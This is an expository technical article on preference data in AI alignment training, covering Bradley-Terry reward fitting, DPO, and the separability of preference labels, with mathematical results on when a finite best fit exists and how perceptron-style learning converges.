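# Separability and Learnability of Preference Data in AI Alignment Training

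## What is preference data, and what is fitted to it?

Preference data is a record of choices between pairs of responses. A person reads two responses that a language model gave to the same prompt and picks the better one. A dataset contains thousands or millions of these choices. After a model's initial training on large amounts of text, developers use these datasets to make it produce more of the kind of response that people pick. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

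Comparisons are popular because they are easy to give. Few people could write down what makes a reply to an awkward email good, but most can tell which of two replies is better. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this difference as the reason the field moved from specifying good behaviour to learning it from judgements. But each comparison carries very little information. To turn these choices into a usable training signal, developers assume that every response has a single number, its reward, and that the rewards explain the choices. Much of the theory of preference learning is about whether real choices fit that assumption, and what training produces when they don't.

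### From the annotator's screen to the dataset

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give an example in which the prompt asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response recommends acknowledging the delay politely and includes a draft with an apology and a new deadline. The other begins "Just say you were busy" and adds that professors have to deal with it. An annotator (a person who supplies preference labels) picks the polite one. This choice adds one preference pair to the dataset, consisting of the prompt, the two responses, and a label for the preferred one.

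The pair doesn't show how strongly the annotator felt, why, or whether a second annotator would have agreed. Some annotators rank a longer list of responses instead, but Halpern and colleagues note that developers often break the ranking into pairs.

The two responses usually come from the model that the developers want to improve. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline. Developers first train a pretrained model to imitate good example answers, then sample pairs of responses from it and have annotators label them. They fit a reward model to the labels, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses with high reward. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became the template, used roughly 10,000 example answers, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning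 (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Tülu 3, a later and fully open recipe, used about a million preference pairs.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the logistic loss

A reward function is a rule that gives each response to a prompt one number, higher meaning better. If annotators always picked the response with the higher number, a single contrary label would be enough to refute any proposed reward function. The Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians, allows for exceptions. It makes the choice a matter of chance, with odds that depend on the gap in reward:

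P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A reward gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives just over 99%. Each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72.

Zeng and colleagues derive the logistic curve by assuming that, on each comparison, the annotator perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent draws from a bell-like distribution called the standard Gumbel, the choice probabilities take exactly the Bradley-Terry form. A different error distribution would give a different curve, so the logistic shape is a modelling choice rather than a finding from studies of annotators. Lambert calls it "a useful approximation",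 which seems about right.

Fitting then means looking for the reward function under which the labels in the dataset are most probable. Taking logarithms and flipping the sign turns this into a loss to minimize, the logistic loss, which for one preference pair is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) = log(1 + e^(−gap))

The loss is 0.69 when the gap is 0. It falls to 0.13 if the reward function scores the preferred response 2 higher than the rejected one, and rises to 2.13 if it scores the rejected one 2 higher. Training adjusts the reward function to reduce the average loss over the dataset.

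In practice the reward function is itself a language model with a small addition. Lambert describes the usual design: a linear layer takes the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers it has computed by the end of the response, and turns it into one score. Call that list of numbers φ(x, y), the features of response y to prompt x, and call the layer's weights w. The reward is then w·φ(x, y), a weighted sum of features. Suppose for the moment that the features stay fixed and only the weights change. The loss for a pair becomes

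log(1 + e^(−w·d)), where d = φ(x, preferred) − φ(x, rejected)

This is ordinary logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a list of measurements. Here the measurements are the differences between the two responses' features, and the outcome is whether the annotator preferred the first response. The regression needs no constant term, because a constant would represent a preference for whichever response was listed first.

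The two responses to the professor's email can be described with two made-up features, whether the response contains an apology and its length in hundreds of words. The polite response scores (1, 0.40) and the blunt one (0, 0.15), so d = (1, 0.25). With a weight of 1.0 on apologies and 0.4 on length, the reward gap is 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1, and the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the polite response is 75%. But a weight of 0 on apologies and 4.4 on length gives the same gap and the same prediction, so this one label cannot distinguish a preference for apologies from a preference for long answers. Distinguishing them requires other pairs, in which the longer response is not also the one that apologizes.

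In practice, training usually changes the features as well as the weights, so it fits the whole network to the labels. The loss function stays the same, but several guarantees of logistic regression no longer apply.

### Three labels out of four, and four out of four

Suppose four annotators label the same pair, three prefer response A and one prefers B, and the reward function can assign any number to each response. Let g be A's reward minus B's. The total loss is −3 log σ(g) − log σ(−g). Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(g) = 3/4, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability that A is preferred equals the share of annotators who preferred it. Solving for g gives ln 3, about 1.10. In general, the best value of g is the logarithm of the odds of A over B in the labels.

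If all four annotators prefer A, the same rule requires σ(g) = 1, which no finite g satisfies. The loss, 4 log(1 + e^(−g)), keeps falling as g grows but never reaches zero.

| A's lead in reward | Total loss, A chosen 3 times of 4 | Total loss, A chosen 4 times of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| 1.10 | 2.25 (lowest) | 1.15 |
| 5 | 5.03 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 0.0002 |

When all the labels favor the same response, no reward gap fits them best, because any gap leaves some predicted chance of a contrary label and a larger gap always leaves less. Contradictory labels do have a definite best-fitting gap, because widening the gap also lowers the predicted chance of the dissenting labels that were observed.

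### Only differences within a prompt count

The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 100 to the reward of every response to the professor prompt changes no predictions. The added amount can vary from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when their difference depends only on the prompt. They show that equivalent reward functions give the same preference probabilities and lead to the same best language model in the reinforcement learning step.

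So preference data cannot establish that a response with reward 7 on one prompt is better than a response with reward 3 on another. A trained reward model still outputs both numbers, but the difference between them comes from the network's inductive biases, not from any annotator's judgement. Anyone who wants a single reward function has to add a convention. Zeng and colleagues fix the reward of one reference response, while other developers shift the rewards so that they average zero.

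The labels do constrain the scale of the rewards, because the Bradley-Terry model ties the unit of reward to the odds. Doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking, but it raises a predicted preference probability of 75% to 90%, and those two predictions fit the labels differently.

### From a reward to a language model

A reward model only scores text. To change what the language model writes, the standard method trains it to earn a high reward while staying close to where it started. Write π₀(y | x) for the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, and π(y | x) for the same probability under the model in training. The objective is to maximize

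average reward of π's responses − β × KL(π, π₀)

The second term is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over responses drawn from the new model. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Some authors, including Halpern and colleagues, use the reciprocal of this constant, so a larger β means more drift. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on labels for responses like those of the starting model and may be badly wrong on others. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps responses varied and stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones.

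The problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. If we call the right-hand side π_r, the objective for any model π equals β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π_r). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r maximizes the objective.

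The best model takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. In the earlier pair, where A won three labels out of four, A's reward exceeds B's by ln 3. With β = 1, training triples the odds of A against B relative to the starting model. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 3^10, which is 59,049. A mild majority among annotators then becomes a near-certainty in the model's output, at least if A and B started out about equally likely. Halpern and colleagues warn that this amplification can turn small errors in the learned reward into large ones once a language model trains against it.

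Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response. The original pipeline therefore approximates the solution with reinforcement learning, repeatedly sampling responses, scoring them, and adjusting the model. This takes a lot of compute and is often unstable.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way around it, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They solve the formula above for the reward:

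r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term depends only on the prompt, and prompt-only terms drop out of every comparison. Substituting this expression into the logistic loss makes Z(x) cancel, and what remains involves nothing but the two language models:

DPO loss = −log σ( β log(π(preferred | x) / π₀(preferred | x)) − β log(π(rejected | x) / π₀(rejected | x)) )

The quantity β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) serves as the reward and is usually called the implicit reward. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely than it was before. Under mild assumptions, every reward function is equivalent to one of this form, so writing rewards this way loses no generality.

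Each DPO step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order. In experiments, the language model could degenerate without this weighting. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO was better than reinforcement learning at controlling the sentiment of text and matched or beat it on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

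DPO does not train a separate reward model, but it is still a Bradley-Terry fit, which matters for consistency because it still assumes that one reward explains the choices. A model free to set its probabilities for the pair above would settle at an implicit reward lead of ln 3, just as a separate reward model would. With four unanimous labels, neither model would have a finite target.

### Human comparisons among other training signals in 2026

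Human comparisons used to be the main part of this stage of training and are now one of several. Lambert places them alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and describes newer methods that merge several specialist models into one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes training aimed at the values in a written constitution, and still lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure for European regulators, lists human-preference data among the training data for the Gemini 3 Pro family. OpenAI's equivalent, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), mentions synthetic data from the company's own models and material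 made with experienced professionals, but not preference labels, so it is unclear whether OpenAI used any. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the reward model trained on human labels with a language model that acts as judge and with training data built around rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual practice with rubrics, in which an AI judge assesses each criterion and the results are combined into a single reward, so the training depends heavily on the judge. None of these documents states how much human comparisons contribute to the final model. When an AI system supplies the preference labels instead of a person, developers can fit them with the same loss, and the same mathematics applies.

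### Fitting the labels and matching the population

Any set of preference labels comes from a population of possible annotators. Halpern and colleagues define the population's preference probability for a pair of responses as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the first response to the second. A dataset is a finite sample from these probabilities, and it is easy to mistake a fact about the sample for a fact about the population.

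A finite dataset is separable when some reward function in the class the developers are fitting ranks every preferred response strictly above the rejected one. A population's preference probabilities are rationalizable when some reward function reproduces them through the Bradley-Terry model. Neither property guarantees the other. Suppose 75% of a population prefers A to B. The model reproduces this exactly when A's reward exceeds B's by ln 3, so the population is rationalizable. Four randomly drawn annotators will all choose A about 32% of the time, which gives a separable dataset, but no finite lead fits it best. A three-to-one split in favor of A is more likely, at 42%. That dataset matches the population's proportions exactly, but it is not separable because no reward function can rank both A above B and B above A.

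Conversely, a reward function can fit every label in a sample even when no reward function reproduces the population's preference probabilities. Suppose 60% of a population prefer response A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, which is called a Condorcet cycle. Reproducing each majority requires a reward difference of ln 1.5, about 0.41, but the three differences around the cycle must sum to zero, so no reward function reproduces all three probabilities. If we collect one label for each pair, the labels form a consistent ranking in 72% of samples, and a reward function can then fit all three without error.

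## When can one reward function agree with every label?

The shortest contradiction is two opposite labels on the same pair, as in the three-to-one split among four annotators. Longer ones can involve several responses to one prompt, such as labels that prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Others involve responses to different prompts, even if nobody compared those responses with each other. Whether those labels contradict each other depends on which reward functions the developers allow.

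### Free scores and loops

If the reward function can give each response any score, independently of the others, the dataset is separable exactly when its win graph has no loop. The win graph has an arrow from each response to every response it beat in at least one comparison.

No reward function can agree with every label if the labels contain a loop. For example, if A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, the reward function would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. If the labels contain no loops, we can construct a reward function that agrees with all of them. We start by finding a response that never lost. One must exist, because otherwise we could keep moving from each response to one that beat it, and with finitely many responses we would eventually return to one we had already visited, which would make a loop. We give the unbeaten response the highest score, remove it, and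 repeat with the remaining responses, giving each a lower score than the one before.

Annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the win graph of a real dataset splits into separate pieces, at least one per prompt, and any loop lies within a single piece.

### Features and Gordan's theorem

A reward model computes its score from features, so a label on one prompt affects its predictions on others. With fixed features, the dataset is separable when some weight vector w satisfies w·d > 0 for every pair, where d is the preferred response's feature vector minus the rejected response's.

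Gordan's theorem, a nineteenth-century result about linear inequalities, describes what happens when no such w exists. For difference vectors d₁, …, dₙ, exactly one of these statements is true:

- some w satisfies w·dᵢ > 0 for every i;
- some numbers λ₁, …, λₙ, none negative and not all zero, satisfy λ₁d₁ + … + λₙdₙ = 0.

The two statements cannot both hold, because taking the dot product of w with the sum in the second would make a positive number equal zero. One of them must hold, because if the second is false, the set of all weighted averages of the difference vectors does not include the origin, and we can take w to be the point in that set closest to the origin. Then w·dᵢ is at least |w|² for every i, since otherwise a small step from w towards dᵢ would reach a point closer to the origin.

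A loop is a special case of the second statement. Giving each response its own free score is equivalent to using one feature per response, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this encoding to write the model as logistic regression. The label "A over B" becomes a vector with +1 in A's place and −1 in B's, so the vectors around a loop sum to zero. Conversely, any non-negative combination that sums to zero must put as much weight on the arrows leaving a response as on those entering it. We can therefore keep following arrows of positive weight until we return to a response we have already visited, which completes a loop.

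When the reward is a weighted sum of features, labels can contradict each other even if they have no response in common. The professor example has two features, whether a response apologizes and its length in hundreds of words. The polite reply beat the blunt one, with difference vector (1, 0.25). If an annotator on a second prompt prefers a response that is 25 words longer and doesn't apologize to one that does, the vector is (−1, 0.25). If neither response to a third prompt apologizes and the annotator picks the one that is 50 words shorter, the vector is (0, −0.5). The three vectors sum to zero, and no weights can agree with all three labels because the first two together require a positive weight on length and the third requires a negative one.

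The win graph for these labels is three unconnected arrows, so a reward function that can assign any score to each response fits them all. Adding a third feature, such as one that counts length only on prompts asking for a brief answer, would also resolve the conflict. Separability therefore depends on the class of reward functions as well as on the labels.

Some consistent rankings also can't be reproduced by a linear reward on the chosen features. *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (Cover, 1967) counts the ways an art judge can rank paintings by a weighted average of their numerical attributes. With four paintings and two attributes, the judge can produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings, provided no three paintings lie on a line when plotted by their attributes. All rankings become possible once the number of attributes is at least one less than the number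 of paintings. With two attributes, if one painting lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no weights rank it first. Similarly, an annotator who always prefers a response of moderate length and formality to three more extreme ones may be consistent, yet a linear reward on those two features may be unable to match the labels.

### Three cases for the best fit

Unanimous labels on a single pair have no best-fitting reward gap, as the four-annotator example showed. L. R. Ford Jr. gave the general rule in 1957 for many responses, each with its own score that can take any value. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, also credit it to Ernst Zermelo. Ford's condition is that, however we split the responses into two groups, each group contains a response that beat some response in the other. Equivalently, the responses are strongly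 connected, meaning that a path of arrows leads from every response to every other. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, show that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a unique finite best fit, once a convention such as "the scores sum to zero" removes the freedom to add a constant to every score.

If Ford's condition fails, some group of responses never lost to any response outside it. Raising all of that group's scores by the same amount doesn't change the score differences within either group and improves the fit to every label between the groups, so the loss keeps falling as the scores rise. If there are no labels between the groups, the loss doesn't change and the distance between them is arbitrary. If the condition holds, any change other than adding a constant to every score lowers some winner relative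 to a response it beat. Continuing that change makes the loss on that label grow without limit, so the minimum lies at finite scores.

Albert and Anderson (1984) gave a corresponding classification for logistic regression with any features. In *complete separation*, which is what "separable" means here, some w gives every difference vector a positive product. The total loss can then get as close to zero as we like, and the fitted probability of every observed label is 1. In *quasi-complete separation*, no w does this, but some w gives at least one positive product and no negative ones. Some fitted probabilities are then 1, while others stay below 1. In *overlap*, every w that changes any prediction gets at least one label wrong, and all fitted probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

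A fitted probability of 1 is a limit that no finite scores reach, and a standard fitting program can run for a long time trying to reach it. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, find these probabilities before fitting anything. They draw the win graph and work out which responses can reach which others along the arrows, using an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the number of responses. For any two responses i and j there are four possibilities:

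| Paths in the win graph | Fitted probability that i beats j |
|---|---|
| From i to j and from j to i | Strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Only from i to j | 1 |
| Only from j to i | 0 |
| Neither way | Undetermined: any value fits equally well |

They then set aside the labels whose fitted probability is 1 and fit scores to the rest, for which finite scores always exist.

Suppose annotators compare four responses to one prompt. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and each of the three also beats D. Paths run in both directions between any two of A, B and C, but no path leads out of D. The procedure therefore gives A, B and C a fitted probability of 1 against D and sets those three labels aside. In the remaining labels, A, B and C each have one win and one loss, so their best-fitting scores are equal and the model predicts 50% for each pair. The dataset has quasi-complete separation. As D's score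 falls without limit, the total loss approaches 3 ln 2 (about 2.08) from above.

Changing one label is enough to move this dataset into either of the other cases:

| Labels | Case | Lowest total loss | Best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| "C over A" removed | Complete separation | 0, never reached | None: the gaps A > B > C > D all grow without limit |
| All six | Quasi-complete separation | 2.08, never reached | None: A, B and C stay equal while D falls without limit |
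| "D over A" added | Overlap | 4.14, reached | D = 0, A = 0.76, B = C = 1.51 |

With the extra label, D can reach A, and through A it can reach B and C, so Ford's condition holds. This one dissenting label moves D from infinitely far below A to 0.76 below it. The only direct comparison between A and B favors A, but the fitted model now gives A a 32% chance of beating B, because A has lost to D and B hasn't.

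A single label can also determine the fitted outcome of comparisons that nobody made. In an example from Butler and Whelan, teams a and b win one game each against the other, as do c and d, and a beats c in the only game between the two groups. Every team has a win and a loss. Yet the fitted probability that b beats d is 1, although they never played, because a chain of wins leads from b through a and c to d and none leads back. In preference data, one careless label would give the same spurious certainty if it were the only comparison between two groups of responses.

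Butler and Whelan then refit the same five games with an extra parameter for home advantage. The home team had won every game except the one in which a beat c. The extra parameter again removes the contradiction, so the fitted probability of all five results becomes 1 and the data move from quasi-complete to complete separation. For preference labels, the equivalent parameter would measure a tendency to choose whichever response comes first.

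### A finite best fit needs contradictory labels

In a strongly connected graph, every arrow lies on a loop, so if A beat B, a path also leads from B back to A and contradicts that label. The Bradley-Terry model with free scores therefore has a unique finite best fit only when every label in the data conflicts with another label or a chain of labels, so a dataset without contradictions never has such a fit.

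In the Bradley-Terry model, only the share of choices that favor the lower-reward response reveals the size of a reward gap. If labelers never choose that response, the data show only the order of the responses. Freund, Grigas and Mazumder (2018) observe in *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* that data generated by a logistic model will become non-separable with enough samples. Perfect separability in a large sample is therefore a sign that the labels did not come from such a model.

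The number of labels this takes can be large. If every compared pair has labels in both directions and the comparisons connect all the responses, Ford's condition holds. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a lower bound on the chance of getting labels in both directions on every compared pair:

1 − n(n − 1) × (κ / (1 + κ))^L

Here n is the number of responses, L is the smallest number of labels on any compared pair, and κ is the odds of the strongest response against the weakest. For four responses with κ = 3, the bound is 96% at 20 labels per pair, or 120 labels on one prompt if annotators compare all six pairs. At 10 labels per pair, it drops to 32%. The bound is conservative because Ford's condition can hold without labels in both directions on every pair. The minimum for n responses is n labels in a single ring, but the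 best fit then gives every response the same score.

Developers can keep scores finite by adding a penalty on large ones. Fang and colleagues note that this guarantees a unique solution whatever the labels are. The size of the gaps between scores then depends on the penalty. In *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, Yan (2014) adds a small number ε of imaginary wins in each direction to every pair that has been compared. In one example, the only comparison between two groups of objects is a single win by object 1 over object 4. With ε = 0.001 the fitted odds of 1 over 4 are about 1,000 to 1, and with ε = 2 they are 1.5 to 1. The ranking of the four objects is the same for every ε that Yan tries. With an older version of the method, which also added imaginary wins to pairs that had not been compared, the ranking changed between ε = 0.1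 and ε = 0.5.

### Why separability is weak evidence of consistency

Many preference datasets have two responses per prompt and one label per pair. If the reward function can assign any score to each prompt-response pair, such a dataset is always separable, because each prompt has only one comparison, and one comparison cannot form a loop. Even random labels would be separable, so separability in these datasets is not evidence that the annotators had clear preferences.

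More comparisons on the same prompt make the test harder to pass. If coin tosses decide all three comparisons among three responses, the labels form a consistent ranking in 6 of the 8 possible outcomes. For four responses the figure is 24 of 64, or 38%, and for six responses it is about 2%.

When labels share features across prompts, the relevant result is a counting theorem, which Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, trace back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. Take n pairs with d features, and suppose the difference vectors are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. There are 2ⁿ ways to label the pairs. The number of separable ones is exactly

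C(n, d) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1) ]

The proof adds one pair at a time. Any separable labelling of the first n pairs extends to the new pair in at least one way, because a w that fits the old labels also ranks the two new responses. Both extensions are separable only if some w fits all the old labels and gives the new responses equal reward. Requiring equal reward restricts w to a (d−1)-dimensional subspace, so such a w exists for C(n, d−1) of the old labellings. Hence C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), and the formula follows.

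Dividing this count by 2ⁿ gives the probability that labels chosen by fair coin tosses are separable, which equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 fair coin tosses. This probability is 1 for n ≤ d and exactly one half at n = 2d. Cover (1964) shows in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* that the drop in probability around n = 2d becomes abrupt as d grows. With 1,000 features, such labels are separable more than 99.999% of the time on 1,800 pairs, but only about one time in 100,000 on 2,200 pairs.

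The formula assumes that the difference vectors are in general position. This fails when three responses are all compared with each other, because their difference vectors are linearly dependent. For example, suppose we compare all six pairs of four responses, and each response can have any score. Fixing one score at zero leaves six difference vectors in three dimensions. The formula would give 32 separable labellings, but there are only 24, one per ranking, so coin-toss labels are less likely to be separable than the formula predicts.

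If a reward model's final layer reads 4,096 features and training adjusts only that layer, the model could fit every label on about 8,000 pairs half the time, even if the labels were coin tosses. On a million pairs, it would have practically no chance. If those fixed features did separate a dataset that large, that would be real evidence of regularity in the labels. These estimates no longer apply if training also changes the features.

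Even when the labels are separable, they may be of little help in predicting new comparisons. Cover calls a new case ambiguous if two weight vectors both fit all the existing labels but classify the new case differently. For random labels with n = 2d and many features, almost every new case is ambiguous. Consistent annotators can also produce labels that are not separable, because the features may be unable to express a coherent preference, as with the annotator with moderate tastes.

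### How far a dataset is from the boundary

Two datasets can both be separable when one would lose the property after a tiny change and the other would not. Freund and colleagues define a measure for each side of the boundary:

degree of separability = the largest value, over all w of length at most 1, of the smallest w·dᵢ

degree of non-separability = the smallest value, over all w of length 1, of the average of max(0, −w·dᵢ)

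The degree of separability is the largest achievable margin. The degree of non-separability is the average amount by which the best w of fixed length gets labels wrong, counting correct labels as zero. At least one of the two is always zero.

The first two labels in the apology example, (1, 0.25) and (−1, 0.25), are separable. The best w puts all its weight on length, and the degree of separability is 0.25, which is also the distance from the origin to the nearest weighted average of the two vectors, (0, 0.25). Freund and colleagues prove this equality in general. Gordan's result determines only whether labels are separable, while the equality measures how separable they are. They also show that the degree of separability is the size of the smallest change to the features that would destroy separability. Here, shortening each preferred response by 25 words would be enough, since the vectors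 would become (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

Adding the third label, (0, −0.5), makes the data non-separable to a degree of about 0.16. This number also measures the smallest change to the features, averaged over the labels, that would bring the data to the edge of separability. Whenever the degree of non-separability is positive, the logistic loss has a unique finite minimum. Here the minimum is at w = 0 because the three vectors sum to zero, so the fitted model predicts 50% for every comparison.

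The weights at the minimum can still be large if the contradiction is slight. Freund and colleagues show that their length is at most the lowest average loss divided by the degree of non-separability. Suppose 999 of 1,000 labels on a single pair favor A, and one feature distinguishes A from B by exactly 1 unit. The degree of non-separability is 0.001 and the bound is 7.9, while the best weight is ln 999, or 6.9. At the boundary, the degrees of separability and non-separability are both zero, so the formula gives no bound. The six-label example with A, B, C and D is such a case once we fix one score at zero. No scores fit all six labels, but an arbitrarily small change to the features would make the labels separable.

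### Finding the largest consistent subset

Testing whether a dataset is separable is easy. With free scores, a computer only has to look for a loop. With features, linear programming finds a suitable w in polynomial time if one exists (Guruswami and Raghavendra, 2009, *Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Noise*). If the dataset is not separable, a developer might want to discard as few labels as possible to make it separable. Finding the largest separable subset is NP-hard in both settings, so no known efficient method works on every dataset.

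Good approximate answers are also hard to find. With free scores, it is easy to agree with half the labels, because for any ranking, either it or its reverse agrees with at least half of them. Guruswami, Håstad and colleagues (2011) prove in *Beating the Random Ordering Is Hard* that no efficient method can guarantee noticeably more than half, even when some ranking agrees with nearly every label. Their proof assumes the Unique Games conjecture, a widely used hypothesis about the limits of approximation. Without that conjecture, *On the NP-Hardness of Approximating Ordering Constraint Satisfaction Problems* proves the weaker result that guaranteeing agreement with more than 14/15 of the best achievable number of labels is NP-hard.

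For rewards built from features, Guruswami and Raghavendra prove that finding a weight vector w that agrees with 51% of the labels is NP-hard, even when some w agrees with 99% of them. A small share of badly placed labels can therefore make an almost perfect reward function hard to find.

These are worst-case results, and real labels may be much easier to handle. With free scores, the difficulty rarely arises in practice, because a prompt with four responses has only 24 rankings to check. In the A, B, C and D example, no ranking agrees with all six labels, but dropping any one label from the loop leaves five that are consistent. The result for features is more relevant to reward models, where a contradiction can involve thousands of prompts.

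Minimizing the logistic loss is easier than minimizing the number of contradicted labels. With fixed features the loss is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. But the loss depends on how wrong each ranking is, not just on how many are wrong. Ranking one pair wrongly by 10 units of reward adds about 10 to the loss, slightly more than fourteen tied pairs at 0.69 each. The best fit may therefore contradict more labels than necessary to avoid being very wrong about a few.

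## What do the convergence theorems guarantee?

Linear programming can find weights that fit a separable dataset, but developers don't train reward models that way. Training starts from initial weights and changes them a little at a time in response to the labels. Convergence theorems describe where those changes lead, which depends on whether the data are separable. Most assume fixed features, so that each preference pair reduces to its difference vector d and the reward gap on that pair is w·d.

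### The perceptron's mistake bound

The oldest of these theorems concerns the perceptron, a learning rule that Frank Rosenblatt published in 1958. For preference pairs, the rule starts with every weight at zero and takes the pairs one at a time. If the current weights give the preferred response a strictly higher reward, the rule leaves them unchanged. Otherwise it adds d to w. It repeats this until it gets through all the pairs without a correction.

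A correction widens the reward gap on the pair that caused it, but it can spoil other pairs that the weights already ranked correctly, so it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. Albert Novikoff proved in 1962 that it does if the data are separable. Let R be the length of the longest difference vector, and suppose some weight vector u of length 1 gives every pair a reward gap of at least γ, the margin. Novikoff's theorem, as *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (2013) presents it, limits the total number of corrections:

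corrections ≤ (R/γ)²

The proof compares how fast w grows in the direction of u with how fast it can grow at all. Each correction adds some d to w, and u·d is at least γ, so after k corrections u·w is at least kγ. Meanwhile

|w + d|² = |w|² + 2w·d + |d|² ≤ |w|² + R²

because the rule makes a correction only when w·d is zero or negative. After k corrections, then, |w| is at most R√k. Since u has length 1, u·w can't exceed |w|, so kγ ≤ R√k, and squaring gives the bound. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, credits this short argument to Novikoff and a more complicated proof from the same period to H. D. Block.

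The bound does not include the number of pairs or the number of features, and it holds for any order of the pairs. In the apology example, the two separable labels are (1, 0.25) and (−1, 0.25). The longest vector has R² = 1.0625 and the margin is 0.25, so the perceptron makes at most 17 corrections. It makes two, which move its weights from (0, 0) to (1, 0.25) and then to (0, 0.5), where it ranks both pairs correctly.

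The bound also shows how hard it is to learn a ranking by correcting mistakes. Suppose annotators compare every pair among n responses to one prompt, their labels follow a consistent ranking, and each response has its own free score. Each difference vector contains one +1 and one −1, so R² = 2. The largest margin comes from equally spaced scores, because squeezing any gap between neighbours would lower the smallest gap. If the spacing is γ and the scores average zero, their squares add up to γ²n(n² − 1)/12. Setting this equal to 1 gives γ² = 12/(n(n² − 1)), and therefore

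corrections ≤ n(n² − 1)/6

The bound allows 10 mistakes for 4 responses, 165 for 10, and 166,650 for 100. A hundred responses form only 4,950 pairs, so that is an average of nearly 34 mistakes per pair. For four responses ranked A, B, C, D from best to worst, a perceptron that cycles through the pairs in the order AB, AC, AD, BC, BD, CD makes six mistakes and stops at scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2.

With two responses per prompt and one label for each pair, the formula gives one correction per prompt. The perceptron makes exactly one per prompt because every pair starts as a tie. In this case the guarantee amounts to memorization, since the perceptron fits each label only after seeing it and no label helps it predict another. To predict labels it hasn't seen, it needs features that several prompts share.

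The perceptron also stops at the first weights that make no errors. Scaled to length 1, the scores 2, 1, −1 and −2 have a smallest gap of 0.32, while equal spacing would give 0.45. Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) note in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* that the perceptron finishes with no errors but has no reasonable lower bound on its margin.

### The perceptron on contradictory labels

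On non-separable data the perceptron never stops correcting its weights, since every set of weights gets at least one pair wrong or tied. Block and Levin (1970), in *On the boundedness of an iterative procedure*, proved that the weights nevertheless always stay within a fixed distance of where they started. Bradley Efron had offered a proof in a 1964 technical report, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published another in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, but Block and Levin found a gap in Minsky and Papert's proof. Amaldi and Hauser (2005), in *Boundedness Theorems for the Relaxation Method*, later worked out how large the bound is for given data.

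Adding the third label from the apology example, (0, −0.5), makes the weights cycle. They go from (0, 0) to (1, 0.25), then to (0, 0.5), then back to (0, 0), and the same three corrections repeat forever. If training stops at a random step, the reward is equally likely to favor apologies, favor only length, or be indifferent to everything. Real data may not produce an exact cycle, but the final weights still depend on when training stops.

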